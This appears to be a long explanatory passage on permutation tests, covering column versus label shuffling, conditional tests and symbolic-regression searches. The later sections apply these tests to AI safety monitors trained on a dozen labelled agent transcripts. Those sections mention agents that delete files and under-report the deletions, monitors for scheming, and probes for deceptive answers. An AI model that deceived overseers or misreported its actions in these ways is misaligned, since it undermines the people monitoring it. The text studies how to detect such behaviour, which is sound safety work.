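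Ojala and Garriga took the idea from restricted randomization, an older statistical technique that permits only some rearrangements of the data. In their experiments, the test clearly showed whether a classifier was exploiting dependence between features. They also suggest using it to look for descriptive features that could improve a classifier. But a low p-value does not identify which columns are responsible, and fifty columns form 1,225 possible pairs.

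A high p-value may only reflect the type of classifier. The naive Bayes classifier treats the columns as independent within each class. On the mismatch set, it gives all twelve transcripts the same score before and after the shuffle, so p = 1 even though the columns determine the label.

Redundant columns can also give a high p-value, even though they are strongly dependent. Suppose two columns are copies of one signal that is right for 80% of harmful and 80% of harmless transcripts. Their sum has an AUROC of 0.80, the same as either column alone. Shuffling within classes makes the columns independent within each class but keeps their accuracy, which raises the AUROC of the sum to about 0.90. The shuffled data are then easier to classify than the real data, so p will tend to be high.

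### Shuffling every column independently

Shuffling every column independently across all the transcripts breaks the link between inputs and labels, but it also breaks the links among the columns. Label shuffling leaves each row of inputs intact, so the learner trains on the same input table each time. Column shuffling changes that table, which may make it easier or harder to overfit.

Correlated columns usually become easier to overfit. Suppose the team records ten measures of transcript length that all put the twelve transcripts in the same order, and its procedure keeps whichever column has the highest AUROC. The best one gets 29/36. When the team shuffles the labels, all ten columns rise and fall together, and p is 43/924, or 0.047, as it would be for one column. When the team shuffles every column independently, ten unrelated columns each get a chance to match the labels by luck, and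 p becomes

1 − (1 − 43/924)¹⁰ ≈ 0.38.

Shuffling adds chances that the real search did not have. Random descriptors raise the chance level of r² in chemistry for the same reason.

The error can also go the other way. Suppose a team stages 32 scenarios, one for each combination of five yes-or-no conditions, and 16 turn out harmful. A lookup table with one entry per combination can fit any labels, because no two scenarios share a combination. If the team shuffles the five columns independently, an average of about seven pairs of one harmful and one harmless scenario end up with identical inputs, and the table must get at least one scenario in each pair wrong. The table can fit very few shuffled datasets perfectly, so p is close to zero even if the labels came from coin flips, whereas shuffling the labels gives the correct p of 1.

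Both p-values from column shuffling are arithmetically correct, but they test a null hypothesis under which the columns are also unrelated to one another, and that is false in both examples. A team that wants to know whether its inputs are related to harm should shuffle the labels instead.

### Inputs that could not occur

Correlated columns cause a different problem for importance scores from a fixed model. If longer transcripts nearly always have more steps, shuffling the length column will produce transcripts with 200 steps and 40 words. The monitor was not trained on anything like them, so its loss on them depends mostly on how it extrapolates. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) gives the example of a medical model with columns for sex and pregnancy. Shuffling the pregnancy column makes the model predict outcomes for pregnant men as often as for pregnant women.

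Hooker and Mentch measured the effect with ten simulated columns whose true coefficients they chose. Columns 1 to 5 all had a coefficient of 1, and column 9 had 1.2. When the columns were independent, random forests, neural networks and linear regression all ranked them correctly. They then gave columns 1 and 2 a correlation parameter of 0.9. The random forests and neural networks ranked those two above columns 3, 4 and 5, and often above column 9, while linear regression kept the correct order.

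To find the cause, Hooker and Mentch trained random forests on two correlated columns, only the first of which affected the outcome. The forests learned this roughly correctly where there were data. In the empty corners, where one column was high and the other low, each tree had to reuse an average from a distant group of examples, and which group it used could depend on the irrelevant column. Shuffling often moved points into those corners, which made the irrelevant column look important. The neural networks' predictions in the empty corners varied widely from one training run to the next, which also inflated importance.

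A correctly specified linear model avoids this because the same straight line holds beyond the data. A column's expected importance is 2β²Σ(xᵢ − x̄)², where β is its fitted coefficient. Correlation between columns does not appear in this formula, but it does affect β. When two columns have a correlation of 0.9, the variance of each coefficient is about 5.3 times as large as it would be with uncorrelated columns, and a coefficient fitted to a dozen examples may even have the wrong sign.

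Small samples made the distortion worse. In a variant with 100 to 5,000 examples, the two correlated columns had a coefficient of only 0.8. With few examples, they ranked above the columns with a coefficient of 1 even when the correlation was modest. More data eliminated this error for weak correlations but only reduced it for strong ones.

Hooker and Mentch recommend dropping the column and refitting, shuffling it and refitting, or drawing new values that are plausible given the other columns. In their simulations, these methods gave the same ranking. They lower the importance of correlated columns, because the model can use one in place of another. In a linear model, the importance depends only on the part of a column that the others can't predict. With a correlation of 0.9, that part is 19% of the column's variance. Two identical columns both get an importance of zero, even if removing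 both would make the model much less accurate. To detect this, the researcher has to shuffle or remove the two columns together and then refit.

The choice of method also changed the result on real data. Hooker and Mentch predicted hourly bicycle rentals from 14 columns. Temperature looked important under the standard random-forest measure but quite unimportant after shuffling and refitting, probably because other columns about weather and season could replace it. Someone keeping only the top columns by the standard measure might have chosen temperature over the year. The journal version, *Unrestricted permutation forces extrapolation* (Hooker, Mentch and Zhou, 2021), gives the requirement for a remedy in its subtitle: variable importance "requires at least one more model".

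Shuffling only the part of a column that the other columns do not predict is a partial remedy. The researcher predicts the column from the others, shuffles the prediction errors, and adds them back to the predictions. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, show that this too can produce impossible values. With two columns between 0 and 1 and a correlation of 0.95, some of the new points fell outside that range. They instead convert each column to a normal scale before shuffling the errors, then convert it back. They prove that the new points follow the original distribution if the columns have a Gaussian copula, meaning they are jointly normal on that scale, but this is hard to check with twelve rows.

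Unrestricted shuffling can still show whether a model uses a column at all. Borgonovo and colleagues cite a proof that, when columns are independently redrawn, the change in predictions is zero only if the model ignores the column. If a restricted shuffle finds no importance, the column contains nothing that the others lack, but the model may still use it heavily. Unrestricted shuffling may therefore be more useful for a team that worries about how its monitor will behave on odd transcripts.

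### Tests that hold the other columns fixed

The null hypothesis people usually have in mind is conditional independence, which means that a column X has no further relation to the label Y once the other columns Z are known. Plain shuffling can't test this. If harmful transcripts have more steps, and transcripts with more steps are longer, length will be related to harm even if it gives no information about harm beyond what the step count gives. Shuffling length breaks its relation to both harm and step count, so the p-value can be small even when the conditional null hypothesis is true.

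The local permutation test described in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) shuffles X only among examples with the same Z. This is simple when Z takes only a few values. If the twelve transcripts cover three types of task, with two harmful and two harmless transcripts of each type, there are 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 distinct arrangements, and p can go down to 1/216. With six types, and one harmful and one harmless transcript of each, there are 64 arrangements. If every transcript has its own value of Z, X can't be shuffled, so p = 1.

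Researchers often put similar values of Z into bins to get enough matches. Berrett, Wang and colleagues warn in *The conditional permutation test for independence while controlling for confounders* (2018) that this loses the guarantee. For example, transcripts in a bin of 50 to 100 steps still differ in their number of steps, and length and harm can both vary with that number.

Candès and colleagues proposed the conditional randomization test in 2018 for cases where the distribution of X given Z is known. It replaces every value of X with a random draw from that distribution, without using the labels, and recomputes the score. The p-value comes from the usual formula, with these redraws in place of shuffles. The test is valid because, under the conditional null hypothesis, the real X is also a draw from that distribution. It needs no assumptions about how the labels arise.

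The conditional permutation test of Berrett and colleagues keeps the observed values of X and shuffles them, but not all shuffles are equally likely. The probability of a shuffle π is proportional to

q(x_π(1) | z₁) × q(x_π(2) | z₂) × … × q(x_π(n) | zₙ),

where q(x | z) is the probability or density of x given z. Suppose 90% of transcripts with many steps are long and 90% of those with few steps are short. For one long transcript with many steps and one short transcript with few, leaving the lengths in place has weight 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and swapping them has weight 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. The test swaps them about 1.2% of the time, so it rarely makes implausible transcripts.

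Both tests need q, which in practice has to be estimated. Berrett and colleagues prove that small errors in q raise the false-alarm rate only slightly, and that in the worst case such errors raise it no more for their test than for the conditional randomization test. In their simulations, their test was more robust to these errors and had comparable power.

The test can still have very low power with few examples. Suppose six of the twelve transcripts are long and have many steps, the other six are short and have few, and q is as above. Then about 68% of the shuffles leave the length column unchanged. Those shuffles tie with the real data under any score, so p will be around 0.68 or higher whatever the labels are. The test is working correctly, because none of the twelve transcripts is long with few steps or short with many.

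Some tests for linear regression do not need q. *Robust Distribution-Free Tests for the Linear Model* (Hilbert, MacEachern and Zhang, 2025) builds on a method that fits two regressions for each shuffle, one with the real X and one with the shuffled X. Both also include Z and a shuffled copy of Z, to make the comparison fair. The p-value is at or below a threshold α at most 2α of the time, so a strict 5% test needs a threshold of 0.025, although the unadjusted threshold was usually adequate in the paper's simulations. With twelve examples and five adjusting columns, the intercept, X, Z and the copy of Z have twelve coefficients in total, so every least-squares regression fits perfectly and p = 1. An earlier exact test described in the paper requires at least 19 examples per adjusting column to work at the 0.05 level. Both methods assume that the outcome is a linear function of Z plus exchangeable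 noise. This assumption may suit a measured quantity but generally does not suit a harmful-or-harmless label.

In 2010, Altmann and colleagues used a simpler method, calibrating importance scores by shuffling labels. They compute each column's importance, then repeatedly shuffle the labels, refit the model and recompute the importances. Each column gets a p-value from its own null distribution. This helps when a learner gives some columns higher importance for reasons unrelated to the labels, for instance because a decision tree can split on them in more places. Comparing each real importance with the largest importance from each shuffle also accounts for searching across many columns.

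Shuffling the labels does not solve the problem of correlated columns. An irrelevant column can look important because the model extrapolates a real relationship between a correlated column and the labels. Shuffling the labels removes that relationship, so the model can't extrapolate it, and the irrelevant column's importance stays low. The column's importance with the real labels then looks significant by comparison. The null hypothesis is that the labels are unrelated to all the columns, so rejecting it doesn't show that this particular column matters once the others are known.

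*The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* (Shah and Peters, 2018) proves that no shuffling method can remove the need for assumptions. As Berrett and colleagues state the result, suppose X, Y and Z are continuous and a test keeps its false-alarm rate at or below the threshold for every distribution in which X and Y are independent given Z. Then its power is no better than random against any alternative. This is because X and Y can depend on details of Z that are too fine for the test to detect. For example, both might be determined by the tenth decimal place of Z. They would then be conditionally independent, but in any finite sample they could look like two variables with a direct link. The theorem doesn't apply when Z has only a few possible values, which is why the local permutation test can work. Shah and Peters' own method predicts X and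 Y separately from Z and tests whether the errors are correlated. It assumes that both predictions become accurate quickly enough as the sample grows.

A small dataset rarely has repeated values of Z, or enough examples to estimate q or make those predictions well. Unlabeled data can help with q, since estimating it takes only X and Z. Berrett and colleagues mention genetics, where genomes are plentiful but genomes with a known disease status are not. An AI developer's logs may similarly contain thousands of ordinary transcripts with lengths and step counts. But if the labeled transcripts include staged episodes, length may depend on steps differently in those episodes than in the logs. The q estimated from the logs would then be wrong for the harmful half of the twelve transcripts.

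## Checking formulas found by symbolic regression

Symbolic regression is a search over mathematical expressions for a formula that fits the data. Ordinary regression starts with a fixed equation and estimates its coefficients, whereas symbolic regression also chooses which columns to use and how to combine them. The result is usually short enough to read, which makes it attractive for a safety monitor. From the twelve transcripts, a team might get

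harm score = (files deleted − deletions reported) / steps.

Even a formula with three columns and no fitted constants can be overfit, because the program may have tried thousands of formulas and reported only the best one. The team therefore has to judge the search as well as the formula.

### How the search works

The program represents each formula as a tree, with operators at the branching points and columns or constants at the ends. A formula's length is the number of operators, columns and constants in it, so the harm score above has a length of five.

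Most programs use genetic programming, which imitates evolution. Kronberger, de Franca and colleagues (2024), in *The Inefficiency of Genetic Programming for Symbolic Regression*, use a typical version:

1. Generate a population of random formulas, fit any constants in them to the data, and measure each formula's error.
2. Select parents by drawing a few formulas at random and keeping the one with the lowest error.
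3. Replace a random part of one parent with a random part of another (crossover).
4. Sometimes replace a random part of the result with a newly generated piece (mutation).
5. When there are enough new formulas, let them replace the old population, keep the best formula found so far, and go back to step 2.

In their runs with short formulas, the population was 100 and the search lasted 250 generations, so each run evaluated about 25,000 formulas.

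Extra terms and constants usually let a formula fit the training data more closely, so a search that minimizes only error tends to produce long formulas. De França (2025), in *Alleviating Overfitting in Transformation-Interaction-Rational Symbolic Regression with Multi-Objective Optimization*, compares two remedies. One subtracts a penalty from the accuracy score, such as 0.01 for every element of the formula. The other treats error and length as separate objectives and discards a formula only if another is better on one objective and no worse on the other. The remaining formulas form the Pareto front, and a person or a fixed rule then picks one. A rule might pick the shortest formula with at least 95% of the best accuracy.

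### Many formulas and twelve transcripts

Suppose the team has ten columns, allows addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, and uses each column at most once per formula. There are 10 formulas of length one, 270 of length three and 8,160 of length five. *ERBench* (2026), a benchmark for programs that discover equations, notes that the number of possible formulas grows at least exponentially with the number of operators.

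A formula that has nothing to do with harm puts the twelve transcripts in an order that is random with respect to the labels. It separates the six harmful transcripts from the six harmless ones perfectly with probability 1/924. If the search tries N formulas whose rankings are independent, the chance that at least one separates them perfectly is

1 − (1 − 1/924)ᴺ.

This probability is about 0.66 for 1,000 formulas, 0.26 for the 280 formulas up to length three, and more than 0.999 for all 8,440 up to length five. The harm score could therefore easily be a chance find, even though it is short. More transcripts make a chance find much less likely. With twenty harmful and twenty harmless transcripts, a million independent formulas would have less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of including a perfect one.

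The calculation is only a guide, because the rankings are not independent. Doubling a formula or adding a constant to it doesn't change the order of the transcripts, so many different formulas amount to a single try. Kronberger and colleagues counted the formulas a search could build from one column and six operators. They found 80,407 distinct expressions up to length ten, but about fifty times as many ways of writing them. Genetic programming kept revisiting expressions it had already tried in another form, so the number of formulas in a program's log can greatly overstate the number of separate tries it made.

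Fitted constants have the opposite effect. A formula such as a + θb, where the program may choose any value for θ, can put twelve transcripts in up to 67 orders, because the order changes only when two transcripts swap places, and each of the 66 pairs can swap at most once as θ increases. Counting a + θb as one formula therefore understates the size of the search. The net effect is hard to work out by hand, but rerunning the search on shuffled labels accounts for it automatically.

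### Rerunning the search on shuffled targets

The target is whatever the formula has to predict, which for a monitor is the harmful or harmless label. The test is the refitting procedure used for probes, with an entire search in place of each refit:

1. Fix the columns, the operators, the maximum length, the search budget and the rule for picking a formula from the Pareto front.
2. Run the search on the real target and record the lowest error it finds at or below each length.
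3. Run the search from scratch on B shuffled targets with the same settings, and record the same list of errors for each.
4. For each length, count the shuffled searches with an error at least as low as the real one, and compute p with the usual formula.

Comparing errors at the same length matters because a long formula can fit almost any labels. If the search on the real labels returned a formula of length three and a search on shuffled labels returned one of length fifteen, comparing their errors would be little help in judging which fit was more surprising.

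The table shows how this could turn out for the ten columns if all the rankings are independent and the search checks every formula. These assumptions keep the arithmetic simple.

| Maximum length | Formulas searched | Misranked pairs with the real labels | p at this length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 of 36 | 0.021 |
| 3 | 280 | 0 of 36 | 0.26 |
| 5 | 8,440 | 0 of 36 | above 0.999 |

The single column is much better evidence of a pattern than the perfect formula of length three, even though it puts one pair in the wrong order, because it was the best of only ten candidates. Most people would choose the formula instead.

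A team that tests formulas of three lengths and reports the lowest p-value has three chances to get a low one by luck. *Assessing the Significance of Model Selection in Ecology* (2020) distinguishes a permutation test of one selected model, which ignores the other models considered, from a test of the whole selection procedure, which accounts for them. For formulas, the second kind of test needs no further searches. For each of the B + 1 datasets, real or shuffled, the team computes the share of all B + 1 datasets that do at least as well at each length, and keeps the smallest share. The corrected p-value is the proportion of datasets, including the real one, whose smallest share is no larger than the real one's. This is like taking the maximum over layers for a probe, but using shares makes different lengths comparable.

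In the example the corrected p-value is still 0.021. At the longer limits even a perfect formula can't have a p-value below 0.26, so looking at them gave the team no extra chance of a low value. A cruder correction, multiplying the lowest p-value by the number of lengths, would have raised it to 0.064.

If the rule for selecting a formula already combines error and length into one number, the team can use that number as the score and skip the correction. This doesn't work if someone picked the formula that made the most sense from the Pareto front, because that choice can't be repeated on the shuffled data.

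The test also doesn't evaluate a formula's individual terms. If one column really is related to harm, every longer formula that contains it may also pass, even if its other terms are noise.

### Gamma-ray bursts and tennis serves

Published examples of this test seem to be rare. One is *Ranking Prompt-Plateau Correlations in Gamma-Ray Bursts with Symbolic Regression* (2026), which looks for a formula for the brightness of the X-ray afterglow of 251 stellar explosions. The search covered all 377 sets of up to three columns out of 13. The best formula combined the explosion's peak luminosity with the duration of a steady phase in the afterglow, and had an r² of about 0.88 on a validation set. The same set was used to rank the formulas, so this figure is probably a little too high.

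To build the null distribution, the study shuffled the afterglow luminosities 100 times and reran the search each time. No shuffle matched the real result, so p was 1/101. Strictly speaking, this p-value is too low, because the shuffled searches covered only the five sets of columns that had ranked highest on the real data and did not repeat the selection from all 377 sets. This probably makes little difference. With about 60 explosions in the validation set, a few hundred extra chances would be very unlikely to produce an r² near 0.88 by luck.

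A more serious problem is that astronomers calculate both luminosities by multiplying a measured brightness by the square of the explosion's distance, so the two would be correlated even if the measured brightnesses were unrelated. Shuffling one luminosity breaks this built-in correlation as well as any physical link, so a low p-value was to be expected with or without a physical link. The study tried to remove the effect of distance by another method, and r² fell to about 0.62. Shuffling the adjusted values would be a more relevant test of a physical link.

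In *Testing for no effect in regression problems*, Ciszewski, Söhl and colleagues (2023) generalize the test to any regression model, using r² as the score. They tried it on linear regression and neural networks, but it also applies to symbolic regression. In 1,000 simulated datasets with no relationship between inputs and target, the test raised a false alarm 4.7% of the time for linear regression and 4.5% for a neural network, close to the nominal 5%.

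They also show how well a flexible model can fit shuffled data. They drew ten samples of ten examples each from a known formula, y = x₁² + x₂² plus a little noise, and fitted a neural network to each. In five of the ten samples, at least one of 200 shuffles gave a higher r² than the real data. The p-value can still be low when a few shuffles do better. In the sample they show in detail, two of the 200 did, which gives p = 3/201, or 0.015.

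Their procedure keeps the model's settings fixed across shuffles, which is safe only if nobody used the real target to choose the settings. In an application to tennis, they tried to predict a score for the speed and accuracy of a serve from sensors on the player's body, and increased the number of inputs to fit the real scores better. They did not repeat this choice for each shuffle, which tends to make the p-value too low. The result was not significant anyway, so their conclusion stands. The equivalent mistake in symbolic regression would be to add a sine function to the permitted operators because it improved the formula for the real labels.

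### The cost and randomness of the search

Reaching a p-value of 0.05 requires at least 19 shuffles, and so 20 complete searches including the one on the original data. The searches are independent and can run in parallel, but the total computation may still be large. Kronberger and colleagues fitted every distinct expression of up to twelve elements to a dataset on galaxy rotation, which took about five days on 320 processor cores. Another 99 rounds, enough to reach a p-value of 0.01, would take more than a year on the same cores.

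Twelve transcripts take far less computation. If the formulas have no constants to fit, the team can compute each of the 8,440 rankings once and compare it with all 924 labelings. A laptop can make these comparisons, about 7.8 million in total, quickly, and they give an exact p-value without random shuffling or random searching. For a dataset this small, checking every short formula may well be better than genetic programming.

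Genetic programming starts from random formulas and changes them at random, so two runs on the same data can return different results. The test is still valid if every search gets the same budget and an independent random start. A team that kept the best of ten searches on the real labels must also keep the best of ten for each shuffle. Stopping a search on shuffled labels early because its formulas are poor, after letting the real search continue, would bias the comparison.

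An unreliable search makes the test less sensitive. Kronberger and colleagues found that genetic programming was less likely to find the best short formulas than an idealised random search that never tried the same expression twice. A high p-value may therefore mean that the search missed a good formula.

### Shuffled columns as decoys

Decoy columns are a quick way to check whether a search accepts noise. The team copies each of its ten columns, shuffles the values within each copy, and runs the search on all twenty columns. If the final formula contains a decoy, the search has accepted a column that matches the labels only by luck.

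Shuffling the rows of the whole table once is best, because each decoy row is then a complete row from some transcript, which preserves the correlations between columns. If the inputs are unrelated to harm, the real columns and the decoys are then interchangeable, so the best single column will be a real one half the time by chance. With 19 sets of decoys, this would happen only one time in twenty. For formulas of one column, using 19 sets is the same test as shuffling the labels 19 times.

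Decoys also make the search harder. Going from ten columns to twenty raises the number of formulas up to length five from 8,440 to 78,680, so the team needs to run separate shuffled searches to get a p-value for a formula found with decoys. The team should also draw new decoys each time it repeats the search, because a decoy that fits the data by chance could otherwise be picked every time.

Benchmark designers use a similar idea. *Rethinking Symbolic Regression Datasets and Benchmarks for Scientific Discovery* (2022) adds dummy variables to datasets generated from physics formulas to test the search programs' robustness. The correct formula is known, so any dummy variable in a program's answer is a mistake.

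Researchers have used permutation tests to separate relevant from irrelevant columns in symbolic regression since at least 2010. In 2017, Chen, Zhang and Xue used permutation importance to select columns from a large set for genetic programming. Such methods can narrow the search, but they don't test the resulting formula. A team that runs a permutation test on the formula has to repeat the column selection on every shuffle.

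### Pruning a finished formula

Formulas from genetic programming often contain parts that do nothing, such as x − x. Rockett (2020), in *Pruning of genetic programming trees using permutation tests*, removes them by replacing one part of the formula at a time with its average value. The original and shortened formulas each produce a list of squared errors on the validation examples. A permutation test shuffles errors between the two lists to see whether the shortened formula is significantly worse. If it isn't, Rockett keeps it.

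On ten simulated functions, with 20 training and 20 validation examples, pruning reduced the median formula length by about 20%. Rockett infers that more than 95% of the accepted cuts were exact algebraic simplifications, which leave the predictions unchanged. Pruning makes a formula easier to read but no less likely to have been found by chance, because the shuffles never break the link between the inputs and the target.

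Rockett also removes parts of a formula that have high p-values, but with 20 validation examples a useful part may fail to reach significance. Among the largest formulas, which could have up to 256 elements, pruning significantly increased the error on new data for two of the three functions in his main comparison. When he trained the formulas on 100 examples, pruning significantly reduced the error for all three.

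### Accuracy on small benchmark datasets

Supporters of symbolic regression argue that short formulas make it well suited to small datasets. Wilstrup and Kasak (2021), in *Symbolic regression outperforms other models for small data sets*, took 48 datasets with at least 1,000 examples each. Five times per dataset, they drew 250 training examples and tested the models on the remaining examples. Symbolic regression had the highest r² in 132 of the 240 cases, followed by a random forest with 37.

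Wilstrup and Kasak worked for Abzu, the company that makes the symbolic regression program they tested. They chose the best settings for each method using the same validation data they used to determine the winner, though this helped all five methods. The 240 cases are also not fully independent, because they come from only 48 datasets, some of which may be closely related. De França notes that 62 of the 122 problems in a standard benchmark are variants of one simulated problem, and Wilstrup and Kasak seem to have taken their datasets from that benchmark.

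Even if the advantage is real, 250 examples are about twenty times as many as the twelve transcripts. De França looked at smaller datasets, where the number of examples times the number of columns was at most 1,000. On these, treating length as a separate objective gave only a small improvement that was not statistically significant.

The same study lists the worst of ten runs for 17 of these small datasets. In 12 of them, r² was negative on the test data, which means the formula did worse than predicting the average. In 11 of those 12, r² on the training data was between 0.68 and 1. When the search also penalised length on small datasets, the number of negative results fell from 12 to 6. Preferring short formulas seems to help, but a team can't assume that a short formula reflects a real pattern.

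### When repeated searches agree

People sometimes run a search many times and trust the parts that recur in the resulting formulas. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, did this with forecasts from 15 language models on yes-or-no questions from a prediction market. He trained a small neural network to combine the 15 forecasts into one. To find out how the network combined them, he retrained it on 196 questions and ran 50 symbolic regression searches for formulas that reproduced its predictions on those same questions.

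Eight of the 15 language models appeared in the formulas from all 50 searches, and one appeared in none. Douven repeated the search to check that the result did not depend on one lucky start, and this agreement is good evidence that it did not. The agreement does not test whether the pattern would recur in new data, because every search used the same questions and the same network. An exhaustive search of all possible formulas would return the same answer all 50 times even if the labels were random.

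Disagreement between searches is no better as a test of significance. *Equality Graph Assisted Symbolic Regression* (2025) measured the errors of all short formulas on several scientific datasets. Depending on the dataset, between 0.001% and 0.1% of the formulas had an error of the same order of magnitude as the lowest. In a space of 80,000 formulas, 0.1% would be 80 formulas, and different searches could return different ones even if the underlying pattern was real.

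Douven fitted the formulas to the network's predictions but scored them against real outcomes. The simplest useful formula took the difference between the forecasts of two models, Gemini Pro and Claude Haiku, and converted it to a probability with the logistic function. He used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, so lower is better. On 94 questions settled after the models' training data ended, the formula scored 0.243, and the plain average of all 15 forecasts scored 0.313.

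However, always answering 0.5 would score 0.25, which accounts for 0.063 of the 0.070 difference. The formula can only give probabilities between 0.27 and 0.73, so it avoids the heavy penalties for confident mistakes. If its forecasts were typically about 0.1 away from 0.5, luck alone would move its average score on 94 questions by about 0.01. Its lead of 0.007 over a constant 0.5 is therefore weak evidence that it can forecast anything. Up to 48 of the 94 questions were among the 196 used to retrain the network. The other 46 were new to it and could be used for a simple permutation test with the formula held fixed.

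To test the whole process, Douven would have to shuffle the outcomes, retrain the network and run all 50 searches again for each shuffle. With 99 shuffles and the real data, that would take 5,000 searches. Shuffling only the network's predictions and rerunning the searches would take much less computation, but it would only test whether the predictions are related to the 15 forecasts. They are related even if the network has learned nothing but noise, because it computes its predictions from those forecasts.

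No published safety monitor seems to have been found by symbolic regression and tested by shuffling the labels. The monitors in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) only apply a threshold to the output of a verifier, a model that estimates whether a conversation is safe. The paper points out that such a monitor can be only as good as its verifier, so a team might want a formula that combines several verifiers, much as Douven combined forecasts. With 15 verifiers and the four basic operations, there are 645 formulas that use at most two verifiers. If the formulas' rankings of the twelve transcripts were independent, there would be about a 50% chance that at least one formula would separate the transcripts perfectly by luck.

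## Checking safety monitors learned from few examples

A team can also build its monitor from a language model instead of searching for a formula. It can train a probe on the model's activations, optimize the prompt of a model that reads transcripts, or show such a model a few labeled examples. For each shuffle of the labels, a permutation test must repeat the steps that use them, and those steps differ between methods. The repeated work takes anywhere from a few minutes of computing to more computing than most teams would pay for.

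### Probes: save the activations once, refit many times

To train a probe, the team runs a language model over each transcript and saves the activations at one or more layers. Each token (a word or piece of a word) has its own activations, so the team combines them into one list of numbers per transcript, for example by averaging over the tokens or keeping only the last token's activations. Logistic regression then finds a weight for each number. For some probes, the team first passes the activations through a sparse autoencoder, a separately trained network that turns them into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at once. The team then keeps only the features whose averages differ most between the two classes.

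The team computes the activations once. Each shuffle repeats only the final fit and the choices that used the labels, such as which layer and averaging method to use. Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) trained probes on four language models in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*. Saving the activations took 4 to 6 hours per model on a graphics processor. Training all the probes, with 1,000 bootstrap resamples, took 1 to 2 hours on ordinary processors.

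Some probes are trained without the team's labels. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, trained deception probes on about 200 simple factual statements. They presented each statement as the model's own reply, once after a system prompt (a standing instruction) to pretend to be honest and once after a prompt to pretend to be deceptive. The probe learned to tell which prompt came before a statement. A probe like this counts as a monitor fixed in advance, so the team can shuffle the labels of its twelve transcripts without refitting the probe.

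Natarajan and colleagues wrote 57 pairs of prompts, each of which gives a probe. If the team tries all 57 probes on its transcripts and keeps the best, it must also try all 57 and keep the best each time it shuffles the transcripts' labels. Shuffling the labels of the factual statements would be the wrong test, because it could only show that the two prompts affect the activations differently.

### Optimized prompts and labeled examples

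*Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (Storf, Barton-Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested monitors for scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. Language models read an agent's transcript and rated its suspiciousness from 1 to 10. The lightest method tried 15 prompts on each of three models and kept the best combination. With twelve transcripts, that takes 540 model calls, and the saved scores can be reused for all 924 labelings.

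A permutation test takes much more computation when the monitor's prompt has been rewritten. In three rounds of manual refinement, Storf and colleagues studied the transcripts a monitor had misclassified, drafted five new versions of the prompt and kept the best. They also used optimizers, programs in which a second language model diagnoses the errors and rewrites the prompt. Shuffling the labels changes which transcripts count as errors, so each shuffle needs a new optimizer run from the starting prompt. If one run took 500 model calls, 99 shuffles would take 49,500. A prompt refined by hand has to be tested on fresh transcripts instead, because people can't repeat their part on shuffled labels.

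A prompted monitor can also get a low p-value without learning anything from the team's labels. Language models train on text that describes fraud and sabotage, so a prompt written without any labels may already separate the transcripts well. To find out whether optimization helped, the team has to compare the final prompt with the starting prompt on new transcripts.

A monitor that learns from labeled examples in its prompt takes less compute to test. In a set of tasks posted on the Alignment Forum, Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 a task description and a handful of labeled examples, then had it score new cases from 0 to 100. Suppose the team picks two harmful and two harmless transcripts at random for the prompt and scores the other eight. There are 6 ways to label the four examples and 70 ways to label the other eight, which makes 420 relabelings. Only the example labels change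 the prompt, so the whole test takes 6 × 8 = 48 calls. If the example labels don't affect the scores, all six prompts give the same result and the smallest attainable p-value rises from 1/420 to 1/70. The test covers only these four examples, and another four might produce a different monitor.

### Training on one to ten positives

Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, studied how well probes work when positives, the examples of the target behaviour, are scarce. They trained probes to recognise spam emails from the activations of Gemma 2 9B, using 1,750 negatives, and to recognise dishonest answers by Llama 3.3 70B, using 340 negatives. The dishonest answers came from MASK, a benchmark that pressures a model to contradict what it says when asked neutrally. For comparison, they trained the same kinds of probe on equal numbers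 of positives and negatives.

Extra negatives helped most when positives were scarcest. With one to ten positives, the five best kinds of probe gained an average of 0.045 in AUROC on spam and 0.055 on dishonesty. With 50 to 150 positives, the gains were 0.000 and 0.007. Tyagi and Heimersheim also found that, with one to ten positives, the share of positives caught at a false-alarm rate of 1% rose by 9 percentage points on spam and 3 on dishonesty. Little of the improvement carried over when they tested the email probes on text messages, where AUROC rose by 0.012 and the share caught fell by 3 percentage points.

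Tyagi and Heimersheim also had GPT-4o mini write synthetic spam from the real examples. For the five best kinds of probe, doubling the number of positive examples this way worked best and raised AUROC by 0.026, about as much as doubling the number of real examples did. Averaged over all 13 kinds, tripling worked best. Performance fell at ten or twenty times the original number. They suspect that the probes had begun to fit the style of the synthetic emails.

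Label shuffling takes more computation with synthetic positives. The language model writes them from the transcripts labeled harmful, so each shuffle needs new ones written from the newly labeled transcripts. It would take less computation to write a synthetic copy of every transcript beforehand, including the harmless ones, and in each shuffle use only the copies of transcripts labeled harmful. Each copy would have to stay in the same fold as its original, because the two form a group.

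The study averaged its main results over ten random splits of the data and used no significance test. The averages plausibly support using extra negatives, but they don't show how far below average a single probe might perform if it learned from an unlucky handful of examples. Tyagi and Heimersheim also point out that spam is an easy concept for a language model, that they probed only one layer per model, and that some of the synthetic emails were very similar.

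A team with twelve transcripts faces a more basic limit, because it may have too few harmful ones to both train and test a probe. The study could measure the AUROC of a probe trained on one positive because it had plenty of other positives to test it on. A team with one harmful transcript can train a probe on it but has none left for testing. With three, cross-validation can train on two and test on the third, but the AUROC then depends on only three harmful scores.

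### The best real layer against the best shuffled layer

Mishra and colleagues used shuffled labels to check probes that separate right from wrong answers to medical exam questions. A language model rewrote 500 questions, each with a right and a wrong answer, in four styles: textbook prose, a patient's question, a clinical note and casual internet writing. The probes learned from the textbook versions of 400 questions. For each language model and style, the paper reports the AUROC of the best layer, chosen on the test data. With real labels, this AUROC was between 0.71 and 0.77.

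With shuffled labels, the mean AUROC over all layers was 0.488, close to chance. The real probes' figures are for the best layer, so the fair comparison is with the best shuffled layers, which scored from 0.497 to 0.622 and averaged about 0.56. On that comparison, the real probes score about 0.15 to 0.21 higher. Comparing them with the all-layer mean instead would inflate the difference to between 0.22 and 0.28.

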